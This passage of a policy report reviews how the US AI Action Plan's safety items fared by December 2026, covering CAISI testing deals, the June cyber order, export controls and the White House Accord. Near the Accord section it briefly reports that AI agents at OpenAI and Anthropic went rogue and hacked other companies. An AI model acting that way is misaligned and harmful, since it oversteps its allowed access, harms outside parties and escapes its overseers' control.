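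The plan partly addresses concerns about workers. The Labor Department would set up a research hub to study AI's effects on jobs and use existing funds to retrain people who lose work to AI. Branch and colleagues objected that earlier retraining schemes in former industrial areas had failed to produce stable jobs. The plan also recommends guidance for courts and agencies on deepfake evidence. Branch and colleagues welcomed this but found it hard to take seriously because Trump had just shared an AI-made video of Barack Obama being arrested.

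The plan does much less on civil rights. None of its actions addresses discrimination by AI systems, and the NIST revision removes diversity and inclusion from the government's guide to risk. Ball could accept this criticism and still defend his narrower claim about interpretability and biosecurity. But a reader who counts unfair treatment as a safety issue has good reason to say that the plan dropped a large part of AI safety.

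### What supporters concerned with safety praised

Bullock's ten highlights go well beyond the core safety passages. He praised the plan's attention to security at AI companies, which he said could not yet protect their models from theft by China or other rivals. He supported tighter enforcement of chip export controls and the use of sandboxes to teach regulators about AI. He even included the passage on deregulation, because it rejected the sweeping moratorium. He told Transformer that the plan had been well received because it recognised that safety and innovation "aren't conflicting values".

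Carson of ARI called the plan "cautiously promising" in Transformer, but in the statement Iyer collected, he said its targeting of state safeguards was "cause for concern". Nonnecke liked the interpretability research, the evaluations and the planning for AI failures, but feared that the funding rule could punish states for stronger safety or transparency laws. This is a direct conflict within the plan, because a state law can impose on companies the duties that the plan leaves out.

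Transformer called the plan "fine" overall. It praised CAISI's continuing role, the biosecurity passage and a proposal to check the location of advanced chips to keep them out of hostile countries. But the writer had expected a plan without even a token mention of risk, so "fine" partly reflects relief. The article also said the plan was not adequate.

Some of the plan's critics also saw merit in the technical passages. Jain called the plan "highly unbalanced" but approved of its support for evaluations and security. In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, the consumer group Public Knowledge found "small steps in the right direction" on evaluations and research. Agreement between critics and supporters is better evidence that these passages have value than praise from either side alone.

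### How Kratsios described the plan

Kratsios, one of the plan's three formal authors, gave safety lower priority than Ball did. He told CSIS that the overarching theme was that America had to win the AI race. He summarised the third pillar, which contains the passages on frontier testing and biosecurity, as "all about AI exports".

When his host, Gregory Allen, asked about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Kratsios said the federal government had a very important responsibility to evaluate them. He explained that biology experts must question a model by hand to find out whether it gives dangerous answers, and that the national laboratories have such experts. But he said these risks must not drive AI policy. He accused Biden's officials of being "manically obsessed with existential risk", and said the subject was an important point in the plan but "not front and center".

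Ball had stressed that the two administrations shared an interest in interpretability and biosecurity. Kratsios described a break with the Biden administration's approach. He said that nobody had been able to define safety when Biden's officials set up the AI Safety Institute, and that its successor, CAISI, should work on the science of measuring models. He did not mention interpretability or synthesis screening. In January 2026, according to the Wilson Center, he summed up the plan to a House committee as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

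The two accounts are compatible on the facts. Ball and Kratsios both say the government should test for catastrophic misuse, and neither says safety was the plan's main purpose. They differ on how much safety matters compared with winning the AI race. Kratsios, who ran OSTP and stayed in government after Ball left, had far more power to decide which items took priority.

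## What had the government done about the safety items by December 2026?

By December 2026 the government had acted most visibly on testing frontier models. Most of that activity came after April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic limited access to its new model, Mythos, because it was so good at hacking. An order in June gave the lead on cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, although the plan had called for CAISI to lead. In July 2026 it was still unclear whether the revised rules on synthesis screening existed.

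### Interpretability research

The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing with Kratsios on 14 January 2026, describes the DARPA action on interpretability, control and robustness without naming a programme or a sum. It is more specific about other parts of the plan, reporting that NSF had offered up to $100 million for a network of automated cloud laboratories, and $75 million for open AI models for science, to which the chipmaker Nvidia was adding $77 million.

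Under the Action Plan, the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan was also supposed to prioritize interpretability. The only step the committee listed toward the strategic plan was a request for public comments in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan came out.

The committee's paper is weak evidence about DARPA because it does not list DARPA among the agencies relevant to the committee's work. DARPA later used the action in its AI Forge report, which counts against the prediction that the promise would be lip service. But a list of research priorities does not show how much funding those priorities received.

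### Synthesis screening

Hopkins expected the revised screening framework by 1 August 2025, the deadline she took from Trump's May order. Almost a year after that date, the Congressional Research Service could not confirm that the framework existed. Without it, the government would have no stricter rules to enforce.

Ball's comments also suggest that the framework was unfinished. In *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional post from late June 2026, he predicted that the administration would soon realise it had "an immense effort in front of it" on biosecurity. He said this effort would involve building regulatory structures, such as synthesis screening. He did not discuss the framework's status directly, but he had worked on the rewrite in government and would probably have mentioned it if it were finished.

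Congress had not filled the gap by January 2026. The House Science Committee had approved the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act in both 2024 and 2025, but it had not become law. The bill would direct NIST to support technical standards that would help suppliers screen well.

Meanwhile NSF was moving ahead with the cloud laboratories. The committee's paper mentions the funding but none of the safeguards that Hopkins had wanted.

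### Ball's estimate that 30 to 40 percent was done

In June 2026 Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the plan, treated as a to-do list, was "probably 30% to 40% done", which he thought was good for 11 months. He also said that some of the work was classified, especially on military adoption and national security. Outsiders therefore cannot check the figure.

It also says little about safety. Ball's examples were faster grid connections for very large electricity users, military use of AI, support for manufacturing startups, and the spread of AI through the economy. He also praised the administration's work on nuclear power, though he said this was not directly in the plan. He gave no example from interpretability or biosecurity.

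Ball's figure of 30 to 40 percent equals 31 to 41 of the plan's 103 actions. Agencies could have reached it without acting on any of the 15 actions in the safety passages, so we can infer little from it about those items.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI had a role in testing before the plan came out. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he told it to run unclassified evaluations of national security risks and make voluntary agreements with AI companies. The House Science Committee's paper lists six such tasks but no budget for them.

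According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Anthropic then gave only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos model, and the NSA was reportedly among the users. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. In April the administration dropped the former Anthropic researcher it had recently chosen to run CAISI. Ball gave a harsher account, writing that senior officials fired the new director within a few days of hiring him.

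On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. These agreements are the clearest case of an agency carrying out one of the plan's safety items and citing the plan as a reason.

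CAISI's staff had to take down the web page about the agreements within days, and a source told Axios that nobody explained why. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) describes a struggle over whether testing belonged in the Commerce Department or with the national security agencies.

Ball favoured CAISI. In the 8 May podcast *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026), he discussed a voluntary "kick the tires" scheme that he and Frazier had proposed, in which CAISI would examine models before release. The three also discussed why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to require such testing.

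### The June cybersecurity order

Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, by then no longer the AI czar, had raised concerns. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version. The final text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it is about defending government systems and critical infrastructure against hackers who use AI. One section sets up testing for frontier models and gives agencies 60 days to arrange it:

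- Agencies create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which ones are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
- Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. They can then give it access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government choose together which partners get early access, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

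The scheme is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, but that overlooks CAISI's agreements from the month before.

The order is firmer than the plan in that it has deadlines, a defined group of models and an official who decides which models belong in that group. But its testing covers only cyber capabilities, while the plan also called for tests of whether models could help with biological and other weapons. The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part through NIST, one of several bodies the lead agencies must consult.

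There is a good case for using the NSA, which knows more about hacking than any civilian agency. Ball called its people "quite excellent" but objected to the secrecy. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the public might not know which models existed, what standards they had to meet or which abilities the government had decided to restrict. He thought a closed group of about 20 people, most with little background in AI, would make worse decisions than a public process involving many experts.

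Others shared this concern. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the voluntary framework. ARI, which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but the groups warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage (ARI, 2026).

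### Limits on access to frontier models

The voluntary approach came under strain within two weeks. In June the administration imposed export controls on frontier models, barring access for anyone who was not a "US person". Ball wrote that it gave about 90 minutes' notice and that it had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, over security fears. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

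Ball concluded that the June order had created a licensing system in practice. The order's text does not support this, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) mentions that the export controls came in a separate letter. But a developer that expects the government to block a release has little choice about whether to cooperate. Ball's more practical complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission.

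The motives for the restrictions are also disputed. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the institute's Adam Thierer said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". Ball saw a mixture of real security concerns, inexperience and politics. If he is right, the restrictions are poor evidence of a considered safety policy, even though they were much stronger than anything in the plan.

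The controls also conflicted with the plan's aim of spreading American AI around the world. Ball had spent part of the previous year assuring foreign officials that the United States would not switch off their access in a dispute. He said the controls "basically" confirmed the officials' biggest fears.

### CAISI after the June order

CAISI lost much of its independence in the second half of 2026. In June officials told it to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ball wrote that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos and could not even communicate with other agencies.

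Its next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no public explanation. By October the body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with Trump's instruction that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said that three of the agency's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the agency. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that agency staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns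 about their independence.

A move closer to the White House could give technical staff more influence. But companies and the public have less reason to trust test results if political officials can decide which ones are released, and the Anthropic dispute gives them a concrete reason to worry about this.

### What Ball proposed instead

In *What Should Be Done*, Ball supported the administration's view that the government had to respond to catastrophic risks. He blamed some officials and outside allies for having spent a year "singing a lullaby" about those risks. He wished he had opposed such advice more forcefully while in government, and wrote "Mea culpa". A draft executive order, leaked about seven months earlier, had called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion".

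He also wrote that he had warned about these risks inside the White House and in his contributions to the Action Plan. This is a stronger claim about the plan than he made in 2025. The plan's passage on frontier models supports it for cyberattacks and weapons, but not for loss of control.

He proposed that private experts audit AI companies. They would first check whether a company followed its own published safety framework, and would also examine how it used AI internally to build more powerful AI. The government could license the auditors. It could then require companies to be certified, or reward certified companies with government contracts or some protection from lawsuits.

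Ball thought private bodies could pay higher salaries, get computing power faster and win more trust abroad than a federal agency. He wanted the auditors to examine whole companies because developers change their models often and a model can be dangerous before its release.

Ball accepted the criticism that a company could write an undemanding framework and pass the audit. He replied that nobody yet knew how to write an excellent standard, that the leading companies were best placed to start, and that auditors would learn enough over a few years to improve on the companies' versions. He welcomed a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that he considered very close to his idea. He was about to join OpenAI, which had said it supported the general approach, though he presented the proposal as his own.

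### The White House Accord

Outside auditors became part of federal policy three months later. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their AI tools from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their own AI agents had gone rogue and hacked other companies. So the Accord covers a form of loss of control, which the Action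 Plan never mentions.

Trump compared the agreement to a constitution, but it doesn't have the force of one. In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the work (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor lead the force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

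On 3 December the task force and the companies set their first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reported the meeting, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding". The dates are:

- By 31 December the companies hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams. They also publish a roadmap of technical controls that covers cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.
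- By the end of January 2027 they have minimum standards for internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that reviews by company boards also have a January date.

None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too soon to judge whether the companies would meet them or how much the auditors could see.

### Did these steps come from the plan?

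Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that senior officials were reinventing some of the plan's ideas "from first principles", including the use of CAISI, technical expertise in government and third-party evaluations. He was optimistic, but by saying "reinvent" he conceded that the officials had not started from the plan.

The timing supports him on that point. The order followed Mythos, and the Accord followed the hacking by AI agents. The June order never cites the Action Plan. CAISI's agreements do cite it, but they followed similar deals that the Biden administration made with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

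The plan's influence is easier to see in the June order's methods. Like the plan, the order relies on voluntary cooperation, rejects licensing and concentrates on national security. It also creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The clearinghouse resembles the plan's centre for sharing information about AI threats, though the Treasury Department leads it, not Homeland Security, which the plan had chosen for its centre.

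Ball's example of third-party evaluation is less convincing. The plan's evaluation actions do not include asking companies to hire outside auditors. The Accord is closer to the private governance proposals that Ball began publishing about 18 months before his June post. Several AI companies had also endorsed the idea by then, so the White House may not have got it from him.
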